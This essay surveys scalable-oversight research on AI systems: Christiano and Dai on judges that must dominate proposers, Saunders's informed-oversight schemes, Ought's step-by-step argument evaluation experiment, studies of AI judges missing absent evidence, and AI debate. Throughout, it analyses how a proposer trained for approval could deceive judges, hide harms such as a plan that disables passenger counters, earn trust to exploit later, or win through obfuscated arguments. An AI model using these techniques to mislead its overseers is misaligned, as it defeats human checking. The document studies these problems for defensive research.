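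*Towards formalizing universality* contains a harder case of this kind. A program predicts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a large table. Each row and column stands for a statement about the world, and the number where they meet is roughly the probability that both statements are true. The program chooses numbers that maximize a particular quantity while satisfying certain constraints, then reads its forecast from one corner of the table. A judge can easily learn from the record that the forecasts are good, but the rest of the table may also contain accurate information about the world, and nobody has said what its rows mean.

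Christiano does not expect the judge to find out why the method works. An explanation could be much longer than the method and much harder to find, and in some cases there may not be one. He would have the judge look for a way to match the rows to statements about the world. A good match would explain both why the numbers obey the constraints and why the forecasts come true, so a judge who prefers simple explanations should come to trust it. He hopes this search is not much harder than finding the method, but calls the discussion speculative.

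If this is right, the judge needs a translation of what the proposer believes, but not the proposer's talent for insight. Christiano gave reasons to hope that a judge could find such a translation, but no procedure for finding one.

### Trusting a good record

For many purposes, the judge can rely on an intuition simply because it has worked before. A judge who had checked a thousand of Ramanujan's results and found nearly all of them correct could reasonably believe the next one before anyone proved it. Christiano allows for this kind of reasoning. The people in a tree can investigate whether a process has usually been right, just as they can investigate any other question.

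The record has a limit, which Christiano and Dai discussed. Call the hypothesis that the process always outputs true statements T, and the hypothesis that its statements are true only when the judge can check them L. Both predict a perfect record on the statements the judge has checked, so the record can't favour either:

$$\frac{P(T\mid\text{record})}{P(L\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(T)}{P(L)}.$$

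If the judge initially thought T nine times as likely as L, the odds are still nine to one after a thousand correct theorems. Dai feared that L could end up with a probability of almost 50%, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on many such judgements. Even at nine to one, the chance that T holds for every one of twenty independent processes is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He also thought L would usually be harmless, and would lead to catastrophe only if the process were trying to cause one. For instance, the process might output true statements to earn the judge's trust and exploit it later. The judge would then have to know what was happening inside the process, because the outputs alone would not reveal the danger.

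How likely L is depends on where the process came from. It would be surprising if Ramanujan's intuition failed on exactly the statements that nobody could check, since nothing in his life would have shaped it that way. L is much less surprising for a proposer trained for approval, because training rewards the proposer for passing the judge's checks, and nothing pushes its answers towards the truth where the judge can't check. The record is therefore weakest as evidence about the kind of proposer that amplification would use.

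### An argument the judge never finds

Christiano's distinction between facts and workings helps less when the fact is a clever argument. Suppose the proposer, while comparing thousands of transit plans, realises that closing the northern interchange for a year will also switch off the machines that count its passengers. The crowding at the next station will never appear in the city's figures, so a plan with a long closure will look better than it is. The judge checks every cost and confirms every forecast in the plan, but never thinks about the counting machines.

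Here the fact the proposer knows is the argument itself, so a judge can't learn it without also gaining the insight. Oversight is adequate only if the judge comes up with the argument, gets it from the proposer or the proposer's workings, or has some other way of noticing the harm.

Under Christiano's definition, a dominating judge would not miss it. He discussed a similar case in which an agent proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. He wrote that the judge will know about the backdoor if it will work. This describes what the judge must be like but doesn't explain how to build one.

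The practical versions in *Towards formalizing universality* let the judge see the agent's training data, share parts of its network, or use tools that reveal what the agent is computing. A judge who sees the argument about the counting machines only has to follow it, which is much easier than thinking of it. But Christiano thought none of his practical suggestions would be good enough without further mechanisms.

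An agent can also be right by luck, when it makes an assumption that any sensible judge would call silly and the assumption turns out to be true. Christiano does not count this against the judge, who had no reason to believe the assumption. But training selects for lucky tricks that fool the judge. He would therefore have the judge dominate the whole training process, including the selection, and not only the resulting agent. The judge then has to know whatever the process learned from all the attempts made during training.

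### Asking for reasons

Dai suggested a simpler solution, in which the judge could give a low grade to any action it doesn't understand. The agent could also explain each action, and the judge would use the explanation as a hint.

Christiano had two objections to relying on explanations. Sometimes the judge needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an agent optimizing for a high grade won't provide one. A second agent could, as in debate, but then the approach depends on whether debate works. The agent's knowledge may also come from complicated patterns in its training data, which a hint can't convey.

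In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders tried to remove the agent's reason to withhold information. The judge grades each action before reading the explanation that comes with it, but remembers every earlier explanation. It then rewards the explanation separately if the explanation contains anything new.

Suppose an original drawing earns 6 points and a clever copy earns 8. The first time the agent submits a copy and explains the trick, it gets 8 points for the drawing and perhaps 5 more for the explanation. The judge now knows the trick, so the next copy gets 2 points for the drawing and none for the explanation, and the agent would score higher with an original drawing. Each drawing is a separate episode, so the agent has no reason to hide the trick to protect the scores of future copies.

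The scheme works only if the explanation helps the judge recognise similar tricks. "I copied this picture" exposes only one copy, so the agent would need to give a more general explanation, such as "I change the colours and reverse the image", that helps the judge detect many. Saunders acknowledged that some deceptive actions might have no such general explanation. An agent might also learn to carry out a trick long before it learned to explain it, and the judge could not detect the trick in the meantime. Training would also be harder because the agent is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation.

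The scheme doesn't cover an agent that can't explain its intuition, even if the agent is completely honest. The veteran planner would lose no points by explaining how she knew the interchange would jam, but she can't.

### Refusing what nobody understands

Christiano accepted that refusing an action the judge doesn't understand might be safe, but thought it would rule out too many useful actions. An agent under this rule can't take an action that works reliably if the reason it works is hard to discover. Later rounds of amplification may produce a judge who understands the action, but by then the agent will have found more advanced actions that the new judge doesn't understand. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People who always refuse such designs permanently give up a large range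 of things the AI could do.

If the judge instead approves an action because similar ones have worked before, the agent may still know why those results only looked good, which leaves the judge with the original problem. Dai pointed out that results can mislead a person in this way even without AI. For example, someone with an imperfect attack detector might try several ways of protecting a network. One happens to confuse the detector, so the alarms stop and the person uses it everywhere.

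It is also hard to say exactly what the rule forbids. Christiano observed that every action has some consequences that the judge understands and others that the judge doesn't. If the rule forbade any action with a consequence the judge didn't understand, it would forbid every action, and a city that followed it could never build anything.

Another commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* answered Dai with a more precise version of the rule, which limits the work of reverse-engineering. The judge would treat any computation it couldn't understand within kN steps as a problem, where N is the size of the computation. However, the commenter did not think Christiano was arguing for this rule, and a prover that reasoned like Ramanujan might well fail the test every time. The rule suits a city that would rather lose a good plan than accept a dangerous one, but it is a worse fit for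 amplification, which uses an intuitive proposer to get ideas that the tree of people could not have produced.

### A rare check with a large penalty

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders observed that a judge need not catch every bad action if the penalty for being caught is large enough. He quoted the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that punishments should become heavier as they become less certain. The judge needs a method with a nonzero chance of catching a forbidden action, and sets the penalty in inverse proportion to that chance.

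In Saunders's example, an agent writes an essay using a library and must not plagiarise. The judge can't read the whole library but can compare the essay with a random selection of books. Suppose the library has a million books, the judge picks 100, and an undetected copy earns 1 point. If the agent copied from one book, the chance p of catching it is 1 in 10,000. With a penalty of L points, the expected reward for copying is

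$$(1-p)\cdot 1-p\cdot L,$$

which is negative if L is above 9,999. With a penalty of 20,000, copying earns about −1 point on average. An honest essay worth 0.6 points is a much better choice, even though the judge would miss 9,999 copied essays out of 10,000.

This works in theory for an agent that knows the rule and can calculate. A researcher who replied to Saunders objected that reinforcement learning agents learn only from rewards they receive. After 1,000 copied essays, the chance that the judge has never caught the agent is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. In that case, the agent has received 1,000 points for copying, and training has made copying more likely. The researcher estimated that an agent needs about $\mathrm{Var}(R)/\epsilon^2$ attempts to learn an action's average reward to within $\epsilon$, where $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the variance of the rewards. Here the variance is about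 40,000, so learning the average to within half a point would take about 160,000 copied essays. A rarer check needs a larger penalty, which increases the variance further.

Saunders suggested letting the agent ask during training whether the judge would catch a particular essay with a particular set of books, so that it could learn about the penalty without incurring it. The trainers could also show it prepared examples of plagiarism and their penalties. The objector answered that the agent might learn to avoid only the forms in the examples, whereas the judge most needs help with forms that nobody has thought of.

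Large penalties can also distort an honest agent's choices. Saunders described an agent choosing between writing an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that the agent might accidentally repeat earlier work. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the judge already knows that work and will certainly notice, the expected penalty is 20 points for an essay worth at most 1. The agent will choose the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be far more useful. Saunders considered adjusting the penalty to the chance of detection in each case, but that chance is hard to estimate.

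In the computer-defence example, the main difficulty is finding a check that works. In the library example, the judge knows that the evidence is in one of a million books and will recognise it. An argument about a hidden attack may not be written down anywhere. Saunders considered drawing random strings of text in the hope that one would explain the deception, but there are about $10^{141}$ strings of 100 letters, so the judge would practically never draw the right one. Some strings might also persuade the judge that a harmless action was forbidden. The penalty can replace a thorough search when the judge knows where to look, but someone on the judge's side must first think of a check that works.

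### What the judge has to do

Whether the judge needs the proposer's insight depends on the task. The judge can confirm a result without it when the question states exactly what a correct answer must satisfy. Checking an answer to the house-number puzzle takes addition, and checking the general solution takes some algebra. Zhu was right that people can check Ramanujan's answers this way without being able to think like him, and Dai's argument about cost doesn't change that.

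The judge needs to know the facts that determine whether an action's consequences will be good or bad. These facts often have nothing to do with how the proposer found the action. A city can learn that a tunnel will flood by surveying the ground, whatever made the proposer choose the route. But in the case of the counting machines, the decisive fact is an idea that the proposer had and the judge didn't, so the judge needs that idea, though it can get it from someone else. The proposer's good track record can sometimes substitute for the idea, if nothing has trained the proposer to behave differently where the judge can't look.

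The judge's most demanding job is to learn everything the proposer knows, including hunches it has never written down. Ascription universality describes this job. Zhu's condition is too strong even here. The judge must be able to find out what the prover believes and how much to trust it, but Christiano hoped it could do this without learning to produce such beliefs in the same way. Dai's objection still applies to how much work this takes, since nobody in the exchange showed that translating an unfamiliar mind's beliefs takes less work than rebuilding the reasoning behind them.

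## Ought's experiment with judges who each saw one step

Dai and Christiano were arguing about judges that nobody has built. Ought tested a smaller version of the question on people, asking whether a group can tell a good argument from a bad one if each member sees only one step of it. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

Before this experiment, Ought tried a more ambitious game. Like the Project Habakkuk example, it had an honest expert, a deceptive one and a judge who had not read the text. In Ought's version, which used album reviews, the judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. For each question, a new judge chose between the experts' two replies in the same way. Ought hoped that players would discover good questions by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only album reviews or the rules of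 this game. One of the more promising ideas was to have the experts write out a complete argument at the start and then check it.

### A claim about a film review

In the 2020 experiment, an expert from Ought's staff read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert. The expert then wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The claim had to be fairly clear-cut, with a probability of being true of either 90% or more, or 10% or less. Whether the claim was true or false, it came with a supporting argument of a few subclaims, each with short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

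The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttal quotations, and said how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and said how likely it was given those quotations. All the judges answered with a probability from 0 to 100%.

These two-level trees had 4.2 steps on average. Ought also tested the main claim without an argument, and a one-level version with quotations directly under the main claim. It analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. Of these, 826 were about claims without an argument, 344 about one-level trees and 1,552 about two-level trees.

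### One bad step sinks the claim

Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. If the judges found one step unlikely to be valid, the claim counted as false, however good the other steps were. This makes sense because a false claim can have several true subclaims under it, and its argument may fail at only one point. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) applies the same rule to solutions of mathematical problems:

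$$\text{Correctness}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}V_i,$$

where $V_i$ is 1 if step $i$ contains none of the errors on a list and 0 if it contains any. A single 0 makes the whole product 0.

The rule can reject many true claims. If four sound steps each have an independent 80% chance of passing, all four pass only 41% of the time.

At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed, so Ought combined their answers by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. If four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at any threshold above that. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges the most influence.

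### What the judges accepted

Without an argument, people could not tell the true claims from the false ones. Their median answer was 50% for both, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. Any success with the trees therefore had to come from the arguments.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each version, it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With the best settings, the two-level trees gave these results:

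| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, here 10 out of 11, or 0.91. Recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, here 10 out of 24, or 0.42. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, here 34 out of 49, or 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51 and avoided accepting any false claims, but it would also have rejected all the true ones.

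The one-level trees reached a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65. Ought did not conclude that the second level helped. Some judges of two-level trees could also read up to 600 characters, while judges of one-level trees could read 400. Factored evaluation depends on deeper trees being able to settle harder questions, and the experiment gives no clear sign that they can.

The good precision also depended on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data.

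| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 1st percentile of seven or eight answers is close to the lowest one. A two-level tree had about 32 judgements on average, so under the settings that worked best, almost any one of them could get the claim rejected if it was low enough. With the last two settings, four in ten accepted claims were false.

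Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average answer was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim. The judges were unanimously right about some of the true claims but none of the false ones.

### The film banned in China

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, it counted 9 claims that the judges wrongly accepted and 12 that they wrongly rejected. These counts give a precision of 0.57, slightly below the 0.60 that Ought reports for the same settings. In 8 of the 9 wrong acceptances, the judges overlooked that a piece of evidence was missing.

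One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

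Someone who reads the four subclaims quickly will probably accept the claim, because three are about politics and the fourth is about the film spreading. The instructions required judges to assume that all four were true, but the claim still doesn't follow, because none of them establishes that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

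The second expert had read the review, but the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. No quotation would have shown that the fourth subclaim is about the film while the main claim is about its politics, though the expert could have explained this in one sentence of their own. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals that make a claim and support it with evidence, but had not tested this.

Another false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of them had already graduated from college, but the clues to their ages were scattered through the review. Ought describes such cases with probabilities. Let S be the claim, q a quotation and t the full text. Then

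$$P(S\mid q)>0.6\qquad\text{but}\qquad P(S\mid q,t)<0.1.$$

A judge who gives this claim 60% has reasoned well from the quotation. A cleverer judge would not do much better, because the facts that change the answer are elsewhere in the review. The argument about China, by contrast, is missing a premise, and a careful judge could notice this without reading anything else.

### A paragraph with nothing to quote

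The judges wrongly rejected some claims whose evidence was real but indirect. One review describes a film about a woman called Ruth who deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck that blows out black smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. No single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph is clearly favourable as a whole. An expert limited to short quotations has little to show the judges, so they can reasonably reject a true claim.

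Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 wrong rejections. Ought expected larger trees to help by leaving room to discuss such nuances. They might, but cutting the paragraph into more pieces wouldn't be enough. An expert could add the subclaim that the reviewer wants readers to sympathise with Ruth, but the judge checking it would still need to see enough of the paragraph. The veteran planner's warning about the interchange may also be hard to check in pieces, if it comes from many small signs that mean little one at a time.

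Mistakes by the experts, such as claims that were ambiguous or not clearly true, contributed to 8 of the 12. Those cases are stronger evidence about how carefully Ought prepared the trees than about whether people can judge an argument in pieces.

### How much the experiment can settle

The experiment gives some evidence that people with very little context can catch some bad arguments. The judges learned nothing from the bare claims, but the steps helped them. The numbers are so small, though, that one more wrong acceptance would have lowered the best precision from 0.91 to 0.83.

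The material was also easier than real arguments. The same expert wrote the claim and its tree, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a two-level tree. The claims stayed close to the text. Because the experts supplied the subclaims, the experiment could not test whether people in a tree would think of the right questions. No one had optimized the false arguments to get past these judges, either. Training a proposer for approval would reward it for producing many arguments like the one about China.

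In other ways, the conditions were harder than factored evaluation requires. The judges had little training, and their instructions changed slightly during the experiment. They couldn't ask questions, and nobody could explain a flaw to them. Better rules might have prevented many of the wrong acceptances, so the failures don't show that the method can't work. Some judges worked on several steps of the same tree. Ought excluded answers from people who said this had influenced them, but it could not be sure that the remaining judges had each seen only one step.

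A larger experiment might have answered some of these questions. Owain Evans announced the results online in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Dai later could find nothing more recent and asked below the announcement whether this was the last update and what that implied for the whole approach. He got no reply. Ought had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, first a tool for forecasters and later an AI research assistant. In 2022, Ought called its findings "brittle". When an experiment failed, its staff could not tell whether they had chosen the wrong task or the mechanism itself did not work.

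### Later tests on single steps

Later researchers mostly used AI models as judges. In one exception, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, people who had not read a story judged better after hearing two debaters than after hearing one adviser. But judges in a debate usually see the whole debate, unlike Ought's judges, who each saw one step.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) came closer to Ought's design in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. They thought a judge might do better if it saw less, because irrelevant text distracts models. One model read a solution to a maths problem and listed the earlier steps that each step relied on. A model then checked each step's calculation in isolation and its logic against only the listed steps. Finally, a simple search through these dependencies marked any sound step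 that relied on a faulty one.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B correctly classified each kind of step in solutions that ended in a wrong answer to a school problem.

| Kind of step | Judge saw everything so far | Judge saw only the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% |
| Wrong in itself | 61% | 75% |
| Sound, but based on an earlier error | 12% | 58% |

The judge caught more errors but passed fewer correct steps. Ought made the same tradeoff when it let a single sceptic reject a claim. The biggest gain came from tracing errors along the links, which the judge did not have to do. Another model supplied the reference labels, and two of the researchers found problems with the error labels in 5 of the 71 samples they checked. Even in this scheme, some model had to read the whole solution to list the premises. The list also contains only what a step relies on, whereas in the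 case of the activists, the decisive facts were ones the argument never used.

A stricter format can expose a missing premise such as the one in the argument about China. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) have a model rewrite a solution as a series of states, each listing what the solver has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem to justify it. The judge checks whether the stated justification covers the whole change. In this format, the change from "the film is spreading" to "its political statement is spreading" would have no justification.

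Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 arguments from 15 fields. Judges who worked step by step caught 29 of the 32 hidden premises, while judges who assessed the whole argument at once caught 20. Both did equally well on wrong arithmetic and misapplied theorems. The test conditions were generous, since Mukherjee and colleagues had found that models spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. On 185 difficult exam questions, the stepwise system accepted 105 answers, of which 91.4% were correct. When two whole-argument judges each accepted the 105 answers they were most confident about, 92.4% and 93.3% were correct.

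The stepwise judges could also see the full proof, so the experiment doesn't test limited context. The format also wouldn't work well for film reviews. A judge strict enough to reject the step from "kids" to high-school students, because the word doesn't prove it, would also have to reject most true claims about what a reviewer thinks.

### Evidence the judge cannot see

Hiding the decisive evidence can lead a judge to reject a correct answer, not just leave it unsure. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that check the details an AI agent enters when it uses a tool. In one case, an agent renting a car entered the correct vehicle number from its search results. The four judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of those results, which ended before the number appeared, and all four rejected the agent's entry.

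In a controlled version with 257 cases, Ma and colleagues moved the correct value before or after the cut and left a wrong one in view. They measured how often a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. With the correct value's source in view, the four judges scored between 92% and almost 100%. With it hidden, they scored between 40% and 49%. Three of them then saw the full history and scored above 98%.

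Excerpts chosen to match the answer made judges too trusting. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the history and showed the judges the text around them. Three of the judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, while the largest accepted only 2. Ought's judges were in a similar position when they read quotations picked by an expert defending a false claim. The best remedy was to have another model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down what the value should be and why. This brought all four judges above 98% in the controlled test, but it requires a reader that can work out the answer and that the judge can trust.

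Judges can miss gaps even when they have all the text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked what was missing. The models of the time did much worse at this than at finding inserted lines. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised their scores by 35.7% on average, but a judge would have to find the gaps before it could mark them.

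Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in judges of medical notes. They altered accurate consultation notes by removing, adding or changing a fact, and showed the judges the whole transcript. Across eight designs, the judges scored the altered note below the original 79 to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50 to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. A judge can look up an invented symptom in the transcript, but a note that omits an allergy gives it no sentence to check.

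People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. But that was a different task, and Ought's experiment can't settle the question because there is no count of how often its judges noticed that evidence was missing.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one was in the note. The method that caught the most omissions did both in one pass and was allowed to reason first. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones. The best ordinary scoring judge, which had to answer without reasoning first, flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. This is a small success for factored evaluation, since "Is anything missing?" became many questions with definite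 answers. But the method still missed most of the omissions, and the model that made the list had to read the whole transcript.

The list can have gaps too. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing and reviewing lists of acceptable answers. The reviewers caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones, because finding a missing answer meant redoing the work of writing the list. Models did much better when a short rule determined the whole list, such as "every word with a double letter", because they could write the rule as a program. No such rule determines everything that could go wrong with a transit plan.

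## Debates in which nobody can find the flaw

Suppose an argument for a transit plan has 1,000 steps. The plan works only if all of them are right, and exactly one is wrong. A critic who checks a single step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. The amount of work needed to be sure of finding it depends on how the critic searches.

| How the critic searches | Steps to check |
|---|---|
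| At random, sometimes repeating a step | About 1,000 on average |
| At random, never repeating a step | About 500 on average |
| By halving the argument each time | About 10 |
| By already knowing where the flaw is | 1 |

To find a flaw in a 1,000-step argument by halving, the critic decides which 500 steps contain it, then which 250, and so on. Ten halvings are enough because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. But the critic has to judge each half without reading all of it. If each choice is right with probability $p$, the chance of reaching the bad step is $p^{10}$, which is 60% when $p$ is 0.95 and 11% when $p$ is 0.8. A critic who only guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance, no better than checking one step at random, so halving saves work only for a critic who already has some idea where the flaw is.

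### A critic with a reason to look

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train such a critic. Two AI agents receive a question and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so if one agent defends a bad plan, the other gains by exposing it. The hope is that the second agent will search for the flaws and the judge will only have to check the ones it points out.

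*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI works through the function and cites the documentation of a library the function uses. The second replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

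Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation made up of $s$ elementary logical operations, the judge has to read at most $\log(s)+3$ bits of the debate. For a million operations, that is fewer than 23 bits, close to the 20 halvings it takes to get from a million steps to one.

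These results measure the judge's effort but not the critic's. A perfect debater always knows which half of an argument contains the flaw, however hard that is to work out.

### The physics debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a project that tested debate on physics problems, with people in all the roles. The judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not solve the problems themselves.

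At first, dishonest debaters won by evading questions or by making a vague statement and deciding later what it had meant. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules so that each debater had to state a list of claims. The opponent objected to some of them, and one objection became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. They also let a debater challenge a vague statement by questioning a copy of the opponent saved when the statement was made. People can't be copied, so the substitute for human debaters was a teammate of the opponent who had seen the debate only up to that point.

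One problem remained after all the changes. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate, although both sides knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano, whose report discouraged Harth, call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they had studied, including questions about an iceberg and a ball on a string.

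Prime numbers illustrate the problem. A quick test can show that a number has factors without finding any. For instance, dividing $2^{n-1}$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of 1 whenever $n$ is an odd prime. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. Suppose a liar says that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. One of these claims must be false, since any number below 100 that isn't prime has a factor below 10, but the remainder doesn't show which.

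The honest debater can find a factor of 91 by trying numbers until 7 works. Barnes and Christiano instead use RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. The liar splits the possible factors into two ranges, chosen so that each is about equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that neither does. When the honest debater picks a range, the liar splits it again. Reaching a single number takes about 1,000 splits. Picking the right range every time would amount to factoring RSA-2048, and the chance of doing so by guessing is about 1 in $10^{300}$.

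### How to build one

The liar doesn't have to know where the flaw is either. Let $F$ be the false conclusion. The liar picks some statement $A$ that has about a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

If $A$ is false, the first claim is wrong. If $A$ is true, the second is wrong, because $F$ is false. So exactly one of the two claims is wrong, and someone who can't tell whether $A$ is true can't tell which. The liar then defends each claim in the same way, with a new statement in place of $A$. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, so anyone who looks at a single claim should be 99.9% sure that it is right.

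In debates held in ordinary language, the liar also chooses statements that an honest debater might make. Suppose the veteran planner is sure that the northern interchange will jam. Her opponent claims that most passengers will change trains within three minutes, and that the interchange will cope if they do. At least one of these claims is wrong. But her judgement is about the interchange as a whole, and she can't work out how long people take to change trains from a feeling that the map looks wrong.

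Barnes and Christiano see this as a general difficulty with expert knowledge. An expert may rely on concepts learned from many cases, but an argument for a layperson has to consist of small steps that don't use those concepts. The concepts may therefore not help the expert find a bad step. Barnes and Christiano think there are far more questions on which experts can rightly be 90% confident than questions on which they could write an argument that justifies this confidence to a layperson.

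The experiments provide examples but no success rate. A reader asked whether other experts could find the errors, and the reply was that the project had not tested this systematically. The experiments are good evidence that a person can build such an argument without much trouble, but they don't establish how often a model would do so in training or how often another model would fail to find the error.

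### Why the judge can't reject every such argument

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can say that it contains a mistake but not where the mistake is. A cautious judge might reject any long argument that draws this accusation, but a dishonest debater could then defeat a sound argument by making the same claim.

Spot checks hardly help when a long argument may have only one bad step. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one bad step. The judge checks 50 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. A flawed argument would pass this test 95% of the time, so the chance that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to about 49%.

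Barnes and Christiano looked for other differences between the two kinds of argument and found one in the prime number example. The honest debater can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. If the proof of the test had an error, the opponent should be able to find it, whereas nobody expects to find a factor of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano therefore doubt that this example would defeat debate. In physics, however, the honest debater may be suspicious only because the approach feels messy to someone who has solved many such problems, and a judge can't check that.

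Length and fragility don't distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones either. Honest physics arguments were also long, and a mistake in any one of many claims could ruin them. They had around 30 claims each when less than half of each argument had been written out. To favour the honest side on one of the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Asking whether the argument matches how the debater reached the conclusion wouldn't help the judge, because an honest expert who used intuition also has to construct the steps afterwards.

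Flaws can also be hard to find in amplification. The copy at the top may split a question into parts that none of its helpers can answer. The resulting tree can look just like one that reached the right answer, and someone may have to unpack the whole tree to tell the two apart.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A random search would find the flaws in short arguments, and in arguments that stay correct unless many of their steps are wrong. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 250 steps are wrong, ten random checks will expose a failure about 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions are not supported by either kind of argument.

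### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, developed a protocol for arguments that are short enough to write down. One debater writes out every step so that a person could check it. The other reads all the steps and challenges one, and the judge needs to consult a person about only a small, fixed number of them. If a model drafted a contract this way, a human rater would read the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

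A critic might have to read 1,000 steps, which is hard for a person but easy for a model. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest side can win even when its opponent has unlimited computing power. The results also cover judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question.

The liar's trick with RSA-2048 fails here because nobody can write out a separate check for every possible factor. But some honest arguments are also too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI's own calculation can be short while the version people can judge is too long for the AI to produce. This seriously limits a proposer that relies on intuition, since a few seconds of intuition may correspond to an enormous number of small steps. In the programming example, the first AI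 would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before anyone objected.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to debates that open up only part of an argument. They gave the two sides different jobs. The prover answers the question and defends the answer. The estimator replaces the critic, and instead of finding the flaw it says how likely each part of the argument is to be right. A debate goes like this:

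1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be wrong together. These imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
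4. The prover picks a subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is wrong, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
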